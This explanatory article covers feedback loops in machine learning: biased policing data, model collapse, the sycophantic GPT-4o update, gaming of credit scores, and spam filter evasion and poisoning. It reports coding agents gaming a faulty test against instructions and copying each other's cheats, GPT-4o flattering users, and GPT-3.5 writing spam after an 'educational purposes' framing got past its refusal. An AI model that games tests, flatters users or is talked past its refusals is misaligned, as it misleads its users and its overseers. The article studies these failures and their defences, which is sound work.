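Dividing one chance by the other cancels out the patrol shares, so records accumulate in proportion to the crime rates. The correction serves the same purpose as the lender's weights, but it discards records instead of reweighting them. It also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions remained noisy. The researchers only had to filter the program's input data.

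These simulations show how a runaway loop can occur, but not how strong it is in any real city. Their crime rates came from estimates of drug use, and patrols in the model neither deter crime nor change how often residents report it. The model also assumes that officers find crimes at a rate that matches the true crime rate. If they searched people more aggressively in one district, the correction would adjust for the number of patrols but not for the extra searches. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail once the recorded rates no longer track the true ones.

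### Training on model-generated data

Generative models, which produce text or images, can influence later models because people publish the output on the web, where developers collect training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term model collapse for the damage that can build up when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. The models first lose rare cases, and eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

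The simplest example is a normal distribution. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample mean lies closer to those 100 numbers than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance.

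The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations it is 37% of the original, and after 500 it is below 1%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that the number of generations before the variance becomes negligible grows roughly in proportion to the sample size.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the formula and keeps the expected variance constant, but it does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. The variance shrinks in almost all runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Random sampling also makes rare categories disappear. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words, and a model trained only on that sample can't restore it.

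Shumailov and colleagues then tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, training each generation of the model on text produced by the one before. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, was 34 after training on the original text and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained only on generated text. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

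In most of these experiments, researchers discarded the old data at each step, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the data and adding each generation's output to everything collected before. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse, while accumulating it kept their test loss the same or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps even when no person wrote it.

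The researchers also proved that, in linear regression, the total error never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's error when data accumulates, because generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i². When new data replaces the old, the error grows by a similar amount every generation. Even with accumulation, the error of a model that generated faces still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures.

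Later theory has clarified when accumulating data prevents collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood models can avoid collapse even as the original data shrinks to a negligible share of the total, but only under certain standard assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that generating more data in each generation can also help. In the normal-distribution example, doubling the sample every generation would keep the expected variance above 97% of the original indefinitely, though the computation required would soon become impractical.

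The remaining dispute is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model collapses if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A model with bounded error can therefore still count as collapsed under the second definition. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) warns that such differences in definition can lead researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same results. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data produces a worse final model than real data alone, which is compatible with bounded error.

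The share of fresh data still matters. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors built up over model generations in a common type of image generator when only 10% of the training data was fresh. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Overall, the evidence supports keeping original data and adding new real data, but it gives little reason to expect that some generated text on the web will make future models useless.

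### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Developers also train chatbots on users' reactions to their answers. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

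OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that score well on such signals, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given right after a conversation can't record whether the advice later turned out badly.

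OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Scores on its standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn approval could be expected to do well on it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

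The ratings were probably only part of the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

### Agents that read each other's work

A model's output can influence other models without retraining if they read it while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with AI agents that solve programming problems. One test for each problem required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted agents as cheating if they made the faulty test pass anyway. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's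 gpt-5.6-luna.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

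Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. The evidence suggests that both matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code stayed the same. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then read them still cheated. Marking bad work as rejected therefore offers limited protection if other agents can still read it.

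Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it encountered an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

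The cheating also did not always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents that could see six neighbours' code, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. In a separate experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

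Every problem in these experiments had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the experiments don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use. The models' weights also stayed fixed, which leaves open whether the habit would last if accepted cheats entered a training set.

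## People who change their behaviour to get a better score

Strategic behaviour occurs when people change their own features to get a better prediction. It can mislead even a lender that records every outcome, because the same features no longer describe the same kind of borrower.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can cheaply buy an attic full of them. The paper models this as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change. If B is the benefit of acceptance and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing features x into x′, a rejected person moves to the cheapest accepted x′ when

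c(x, x′) < B

and otherwise stays put. The institution wants the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded. In this model the right decision depends on a person's original features, so a change never makes anyone a better candidate.

### A threshold and one feature

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and their natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those with a natural score of at least 60 would repay, and the rest would default. A loan is worth €200 to an applicant. Applicants can raise their scores, but each extra point costs them €20 and doesn't change whether they would repay.

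In this example, a loan is worth €200 to an applicant and each extra point on the score costs €20. If the lender publishes a threshold of 60, anyone above 50 can reach it for less than €200. The 100 applicants between 50 and 60 therefore buy the points they need, get loans and default. At a threshold of 70, these applicants would have to spend more on points than the loan is worth, so they don't buy any. Applicants between 60 and 70 buy their missing points and get loans. To keep out the applicants who would default, the lender has to raise the threshold by the benefit of the loan divided by the cost per point, here 200/20 = 10 points.

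| Published threshold | Defaulters accepted | Good payers rejected | Average cost of acceptance for a good payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | €0 |
| 65 | 50 | 0 | €6.25 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | €25 |
| 75 | 0 | 50 | €56.25 |

The last column shows the social burden, as defined in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). This is the average amount that good payers would have to spend to be accepted, including those who decide that the loan isn't worth it. The paper proves that any rule more accurate than the ordinary threshold increases this burden, provided that features which promise better outcomes always cost more to reach. Most earlier work recommended the most accurate rule, which is 70 here. An institution that also cared about the burden might choose a threshold between 60 and 70.

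Some good payers are refused loans if they find it harder to raise their scores. Suppose half the applicants at every score pay €40 a point, so they can gain at most five points. At a threshold of 70, the lender rejects 25 of them, with natural scores between 60 and 65, who would have repaid. At 65, it would accept those 25, but also 25 defaulters from the other half, who pay €20 a point. The lender makes 25 mistakes at either threshold. If it earns €30 on a good loan and loses €70 on a default, it would choose 70 and reject the 25 good payers.

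Raising the cutoff from 65 to 70 increases the average burden from €12.50 to €50 in the high-cost half and from €6.25 to €25 in the other half, so the gap between them grows from €6.25 to €25. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens in this way as an institution makes its rule more robust to gaming.

### Why retraining is not enough

In the case where everyone pays €20 a point, a lender that only reacted to defaults would never reach a threshold of 70. The 100 people who gather at a threshold of 60 all default, so the lender raises it to 61, where a slightly better group gathers. The lender keeps raising the threshold until it reaches 67, where 70 of the 100 people at the threshold repay. It needs 70% of borrowers to repay to break even, so it stops there. If it had gone straight to 70, it would have earned €3,000 on the 100 loans at the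 threshold. In the terms of performative prediction, 67 is stable and 70 is optimal.

Retraining can also leave large errors in the early rounds. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) simulated a rule with three features. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on all the accumulated data reduced the error to 1,491, then 10, and eventually 7.19. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of 6.86 from the start, so its main advantage was avoiding the large errors of the first rounds.

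An institution can anticipate people's changes only if it knows what those changes cost them, and with many features the calculation may be intractable. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call separable costs, where each set of features has its own cost and changing from one set to another costs the difference. Everyone who changes then chooses the accepted features with the lowest cost, so the institution only has to rank people by cost and choose a threshold. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding even a locally optimal rule takes more than polynomial time, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

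### Goodhart's law

Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg and colleagues give as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The strategic classification model adds a way to work out who will change their behaviour, by how much, and how that affects accuracy. It also shows that the law does not always hold. With a threshold of 70 and equal costs of raising a score, the score still separates good payers from defaulters perfectly, even though everyone knows the rule.

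The damage from manipulation depends largely on who finds it easy. If a reward rises steadily with a feature and everyone can change that feature equally easily, everyone moves by the same amount. People waste effort, but predictions need not get worse. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the squared error of an ordinary rule rose from 24.6 to 80.1 when manipulation was harder for the people the institution wanted to select than for others. When it was easier for them, the error fell to 20.5, because a manipulated feature had become a sign of the quality the institution wanted.

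### Gaming and improvement

All this assumes that people change only their features. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) separates gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome, from improvement, which makes the outcome better. Telling the two apart requires a counterfactual judgement about what would have happened to the same person if they had changed their features.

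Lipton used credit scores as an example of gaming. The scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, partly because people can interpret it. The features included the debt ratio and the number of accounts in good standing. Borrowers can lower the ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, or open new accounts to raise the number in good standing. FICO and Experian, a credit bureau, suggested guides to improving one's rating. Lipton argued that such strategies leave a person's ability to repay unchanged and may destroy the score's predictive power.

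That is true of credit limits, but not of everything that raises a score. Podimata (2025) points out in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that paying off old debt does make someone more creditworthy. Much of this literature divides features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and proxies, which don't. The debt ratio doesn't fit neatly into either group. Someone who owes €2,000 on a €5,000 limit has a ratio of 40%, and can halve it either by getting the limit raised to €10,000 or by repaying €1,000. A model that receives only the ratio cannot distinguish these two cases, though only repayment halves the debt.

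Milli and colleagues note that creditworthy people, as well as bad payers, open accounts just to raise their scores. The threshold example predicts this once a lender has raised its standard to allow for gaming.

A lender should raise its threshold if applicants are gaming the score, but keep it where it is if they are really improving. If the applicants scoring between 50 and 60 became good payers by reaching 60, a lender that kept its threshold at 60 would gain 100 good borrowers. Raising it to 70 would put acceptance out of their reach and leave them no reason to improve.

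An institution has to know which changes cause better outcomes if it is to reward improvement without rewarding gaming. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) notes that designing such incentives is at least as hard as causal inference, but proposes using people's responses as evidence. If a lender starts rewarding low debt ratios and repayment improves among those who respond, the change in the ratio probably helped. If repayment stays the same, most of the response was probably gaming. The lender would learn this only after making the loans, and would still have to rule out other causes, such as a recovering economy.

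### Publishing the rule

People can contest a decision, or work towards a better one, only if they know something about the reasons for it. European Union data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The usual objection is that this information also teaches people to game the rule. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports that lenders who score borrowers on their phone use face more fraud as borrowers learn which behaviours raise their credit limits, and that several of these lenders have restricted lending.

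Secrecy is an unreliable defence, though. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. A secret rule can also mislead the people the institution wants to accept. Suppose the lender secretly requires a score of 70, but applicants believe the threshold is 60. Good payers between 60 and 70 see no reason to raise their scores, so the lender rejects all 100 of them. If it had published the threshold, it would have made no mistakes. In theoretical work that Podimata describes, secrecy can lower an institution's error, but it can also raise it, because people's responses are easier to predict when the rule is published.

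Björkegren and colleagues measured how much worse a decision rule performs when people can see it, in a field experiment with about 1,500 smartphone owners in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones. In the first stage, it paid them to change single behaviours, such as sending more texts, which showed how easily they could change each one. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours. In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone whose phone use resembled that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly varied whether the rule was designed to account for manipulation and whether participants could see it.

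| Rule | Typical error when secret | Typical error when published | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Trained to anticipate manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Designing the rule to anticipate manipulation roughly halved the performance lost by publishing it, but the published rule still did worse than an ordinary secret one. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of secrecy, because the researchers made sure that nobody faced a secret rule after seeing a published one for the same characteristic, whereas real borrowers can spend years sharing what they learn about a rule.

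The size of the disclosure effect is also uncertain. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people they had never paid to change the relevant behaviours. In this group the error was lower when the rule was published than when it was secret, at $4.68 rather than $5.12 for the ordinary rule and $4.11 rather than $4.41 for the other. The estimates for secret rules have wide margins of error, so I wouldn't conclude that disclosure helped, but I would treat the 23% figure with some caution. Gaming could also reduce the rules' accuracy only slightly, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment could measure the harm from gaming but not any benefit from improvement, because sending different texts could not make anyone a high earner.

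An institution can sometimes publish part of its reasoning and keep the rest secret. Podimata describes one model in which the institution releases just enough information for qualified people to pass, while unqualified people still know too little to game the rule. An institution can also give rejected applicants explanations that suggest specific changes, chosen to encourage real improvement. Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, but approximate methods exist.

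Disclosure can also be dishonest. The lender could publish a threshold of 60 while requiring slightly more. The 100 applicants between 50 and 60 would spend €10,000 in total to reach exactly 60, and the lender would reject them all. Almost no good payer would have to spend anything. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, prove that an institution can lower its own risk by showing people one model and deciding with another. They also find that concern for its reputation would not restrain the institution enough to protect users, and they call for regulation. A right to an explanation gives people little protection unless someone checks that the explanation describes the model in use.

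### Applicants and adversaries

Early research on adversarial learning often used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues argue that such games describe applicants poorly, because a good student and a good college both benefit from an admission. A spammer and a mail provider have no such common interest. Spammers still can't change their messages freely, since a message without its malicious link is useless to them, but they differ from applicants in several other ways that make them harder to anticipate.

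A loan applicant normally applies under their own name, and a default stays on their record. An adversary can discard an identity as soon as it gets a bad reputation, so records of past behaviour provide little protection. New identities also make it easier to probe a secret rule. Someone who halves the remaining range with each attempt can locate a threshold on a 100-point scale to within a point in seven attempts. An honest borrower who applies once a year would need seven years to do this, but a fraudster with seven false names could do it in an afternoon. Brokers who send in trial applications fall between the two, because they probe the rule as adversaries do, but their clients may be able to repay.

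Adversaries may also corrupt the data used to train the next model. An applicant who games a published threshold changes only their own case, but a fraud ring could take out small loans for dozens of invented borrowers with similar details and repay them all. After retraining, the lender's model would rate such borrowers as safe, and the ring could then take out large loans without repaying them.

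## Spam filtering

Spam filters face adversaries of this kind every day, so how well a filter works depends partly on what spammers have learned about it.

### A filter that adds up words

By the early 2000s the standard spam filter was naive Bayes, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. In training it counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. It then scores a new message by adding logarithms:

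log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. A message contains "refinance", which is 8 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail; "guaranteed", which is 5 times as common; and "meeting", which is half as common. Its other words are equally common in both and add nothing to the score. With natural logarithms, the score is 2.08 + 1.61 − 0.69 = 3.0, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, or a 95% probability, that the message is spam.

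The spammer now pastes ten ordinary words below the offer, each 0.7 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each word adds log 0.7, or about −0.36, to the score, so together they lower it from +3 to about −0.6. The probability of spam falls to 36%, although the offer is the same and the reader can ignore the extra words. The filter is called naive because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, so it counts ten words from one pasted paragraph as ten separate pieces of evidence that the message is legitimate.

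In practice the spammer needs to add even fewer words, because losing a legitimate message is worse than letting spam through. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point, a missed spam message −1 and a lost legitimate message −10. The filter should then flag a message only if the odds of spam exceed 11/2 = 5.5, which is a score of 1.7. Four added words are enough to bring a message with a score of +3 below that threshold.

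### The game between filter and spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, formalized this contest as a game, and knew of no earlier systematic treatment. The spammer can alter spam but not other people's legitimate mail. Each alteration loses the spammer some utility, and each spam message that gets through gains some. Like an applicant in strategic classification, the spammer therefore chooses the change that gets a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes it only if the gain is larger.

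The filter can reply by allowing for disguises. For each message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′.

A message that scores just below the old threshold and contains several reassuring words now looks suspicious, because a lot of disguised spam would fit that description.

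Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. At the ten-to-one penalty, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, it missed all 481. The filter that allowed for disguises missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the filter that allowed for disguises missed 164.

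These results, and the new filter's optimality, depend on the spammer continuing to play against the old filter. Using the new filter gives the spammer a reason to change. The new filter is designed on the assumption that any spam that is easy to disguise will arrive disguised. Taken literally, its formula gives such a message a spam probability of zero if it arrives unaltered, so the spammer's best reply is to go back to sending the original.

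In a simulation of repeated play, the spammer and the filter never reached a stable pair of strategies. Words that the spammer added became common in spam and stopped helping it get through. Once the spammer dropped them, they became associated with legitimate email again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies exists if every change either has the same fixed cost or is impossible, but left the general case open. They also pointed out that methods for ordinary concept drift don't solve the problem, because they don't allow the change in the data to depend on the classifier.

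The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's word weights. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic, but showed that an attacker can learn enough to evade a linear filter, which adds up weighted features as naive Bayes does. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, a 2025 review by Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, reports that in another study by Lowd and Meek, a fairly small number of easily found words got about half of the blocked spam through.

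### Corrupting the training data

Adding innocent words to spam is an evasion attack, which changes the messages but not the filter. In a poisoning attack, the adversary sends messages that will end up in the training data, to make the next version of the filter worse.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison the training data of SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Recipients correctly label these messages as spam, so the retrained filter treats the ordinary words as evidence of spam. It then starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder, until users have to search that folder or switch the filter off.

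With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack messages were enough to make SpamBayes useless to most people. So few are needed partly because a small number of messages can greatly change how common a rare word is in spam. Suppose a word appears in 5 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages. After 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages. It goes from being a fifth as common in spam as in legitimate messages to 20 times as common. In a naive Bayes filter, its contribution to a message's spam score would rise from −1.6 to +3.0.

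The attack is easier to notice than the 1% figure suggests, because its messages are very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail. A narrower version needs less text. For example, a contractor who wants to hide rivals' bids could send spam containing the rivals' names and products. Attackers who could guess a target message's wording well kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

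Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that measures how each new message affects the filter's accuracy and leaves out those that seriously reduce it. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that this defence stopped the broad attack completely, but that the narrow one remained hard to prevent.

Spammers have tried to make spam look legitimate in the training data. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts on Google's Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein, who worked at Google, recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. A provider should also compare each retrained filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and release it only if it classifies a fixed set of known messages correctly.

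User reports are another case of selective labels, and they can mislead a filter even without an attack. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that users report only the filter's mistakes, and many users never report anything. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam is even harder to find, because few people look in their spam folders.

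### Testing the filters people use

Researchers usually group evasion attacks by how much of the text they change. Character-level attacks misspell or break up telltale words, or replace letters with lookalikes. Word-level attacks add, delete or replace words, and sentence- and paragraph-level attacks rewrite longer passages.

Attacks differ greatly in strength. On one collection of real mail, Hotoğlu and colleagues replaced the words that most strongly indicated spam with tokens that the filters did not recognise. The accuracy of one neural network fell from 98.6% to 55.4%. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 96.3%. That network was an easy target because the researchers had used it to choose the words. Three other networks kept accuracies of 76% to 89% under the stronger attack. Such tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a message that has lost its key words may no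 longer work as advertising.

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested the spam filters in three messaging apps that people already have on their phones, along with three online spam-checking services and 11 openly available models. The test set had 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate text messages from a collection covering 2012 to 2024. They tested the apps by sending messages to real phones from a newly registered SIM card, so the sender had no history and each app had to judge the text.

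They also tested whether disguised messages arrived intact. Invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets did, on both an Android phone and an iPhone, by SMS and by its internet-based successor, RCS. Control characters that reverse the order of the text did not, so the researchers didn't count that attack as a real threat. They sent ten messages for each combination of attack, phone and delivery method, all from one SIM card in one country, and other networks may treat such characters differently.

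Every system missed more than 5% of the ordinary, undisguised spam.

| System | Type | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | App | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | App | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | App | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Plino | Online service | 16.6% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | Online service | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| Spam Hunter | Online service | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| Most accurate open model | Open model | 9.4% | 0.6% |

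The online services do badly partly because their developers designed them for email or general text, but this reason does not apply to the apps. On a separate sample of spam, the three apps caught 79% to 90% of undisguised messages. They caught 43% to 46% when the messages contained invisible characters, and 40% to 43% when they contained look-alike letters. Visible misspellings reduced detection less, though an extra space inside a word lowered it to around half.

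### Training on disguised messages

One response is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled examples of disguised spam to the training data. Salman and colleagues tried it on a filter they built from BERT, a pre-trained language model that developers often adapt to classify text. Before adversarial training, the filter caught 99.0% of undisguised spam but only 41.3% of spam with look-alike letters. After training on examples of every attack, it caught 99.5% of the look-alike spam, but the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to 0.8%.

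Spammers will also use disguises that the developers haven't collected. To test this, the researchers trained another copy on only two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on the rest. It came within 2.3 percentage points of the fully trained version on unseen visible attacks, such as swapped letters and extra spaces, but it caught 79.7% of spam with look-alike letters, almost 20 points less than the fully trained version.

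Salman and colleagues attribute the difference to encoding. A misspelled word keeps most of its original letters, whereas a look-alike letter has a different character code even though it looks the same to a person. Some protection carried over, since detection of look-alike spam almost doubled from 41.3%. But a developer who had tested only visible misspellings would have overestimated how well the filter handled other disguises.

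An attack that fools one text classifier often fails against another, especially if the two divide text into pieces differently. Adding two other types of model to the partly trained BERT filter, and flagging a message if any of the three classed it as spam, further raised detection of look-alike spam from 79.7% to 88.6%. Requiring a majority of the three reduced detection to 48.6%, because the same disguise often defeated the other two models.

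The any-vote rule also combines the models' false alarms, and the ensemble flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages. Suppose 500 of 10,000 incoming messages are spam, none of it disguised. At the measured rates, the fully trained BERT filter would catch 493 and flag 78 legitimate messages. The ensemble would catch 497 but flag 279 legitimate messages, more than a third of everything it flagged. An ensemble of all seven of the researchers' models, none trained on disguised spam, would catch 499 and flag about 1,080 legitimate messages.

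The ensemble is worth using only if enough spam arrives in disguises that the developers haven't trained on. Training on examples of look-alike letters worked better against them than the ensemble did and caused fewer false alarms. Salman and colleagues recommend the smallest ensemble or a stricter voting rule for bank alerts and login codes, where a lost message can lock someone out of an account. They would use the larger ensembles only for traffic with a lot of marketing, where people can better tolerate a lost message.

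### How filters go out of date

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes one person's mail, in which the daily share of spam varied between 32% and 90% within a month. In a naive Bayes filter, a change from 32% to 90% would by itself move the first term of the score by about 3, as much as the entire score of the "refinance" message. Prior correction can deal with this if the filter keeps its estimate of the spam share up to date.

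The vocabulary of spam also changes. In a 2002 archive of spam, Fawcett found that some words, such as "free" and "click", recurred all year, while others appeared in short bursts. "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in the same week, when a wave of messages asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. A filter trained before that week would have had little data linking either word to spam.

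There are few dated measurements of how fast spam filters get worse on real mail, partly because people rarely share their private correspondence. Fawcett knew of no public collection of anyone's personal email arranged by date. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) gives figures for a related task, recognising the web addresses used in phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords or other personal information. A filter trained on 2016 data detected 86.3% of phishing addresses from 2016, 56.2% from 2019, 65.9% from 2021 and 56.9% from 2024.

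A filter trained on 2021 data detected 68.9% of the 2024 addresses, 12 percentage points more than the one trained on 2016 data, but both wrongly flagged about a fifth of legitimate addresses. A filter trained on 2019 data detected 68.1%, almost as many as the 2021 filter.

These figures probably overstate the effect of time. Each year's addresses came from a different dataset, so some of the loss may reflect differences in data collection, and steady ageing would not explain the recovery in 2021. But a change of source does not always matter much. Dalvi and colleagues' filters, trained on the linguistics list, performed only marginally worse on an unrelated collection of mail, whereas the simulated spammer had completely defeated ordinary naive Bayes by adding words.

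### Spam written by language models

A language model can write fluent spam without the clumsy phrases that filters have learned, and can word every copy differently. Hotoğlu and colleagues warn that such messages may get past filters. Their tests included emails written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which refused a direct request for spam but complied when the researchers said the emails were for educational purposes.

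The example prompt asked for an offer that sounded too good to be true and urged the reader to click a suspicious link. The resulting messages included offers of a free holiday in the Maldives and a free phone with every purchase. Filters have dealt with offers like these for decades, so tests on them can reveal little about whether filters would catch an ordinary-looking invoice that a spammer had asked a language model to write. Messages written for an experiment also cannot show how much real spam comes from language models, or whether it reaches more inboxes than other spam.

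There is better evidence that filters have trouble detecting plausible spam, whoever writes it. Salman and colleagues sorted 200 spam messages that the open models had missed. Just over half were promotions, which often resemble the marketing that people sign up for, and others imitated account alerts. The apps also often missed messages without obvious signs of spam, such as fake notices about resetting a bank password. If language models make it easy to write more messages like these, filters that use only the text should miss more spam, though how much more is still unknown.

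### Why filters also judge the sender

Gmail judged mail partly by its source, which spammers cannot change by rewording a message. Taylor and colleagues explain that it counted how much spam and legitimate mail came from each internet address and domain, using both its own classifications and users' reports. It sent mail from sources with very poor records straight to the spam folder and passed every source's reputation score to the rest of the system.

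Reputation is useful because the spammer can't improve it by adding words. Suppose the message that ten ordinary words lowered to −0.6 came from an address whose mail is ten times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If a naive Bayes filter counted the sender as one more piece of evidence, the score would rise by log 10, or 2.3, to +1.7, bringing the probability of spam back to 85%. Text is still necessary when the sender has no history or when a criminal has just taken over a trusted account.

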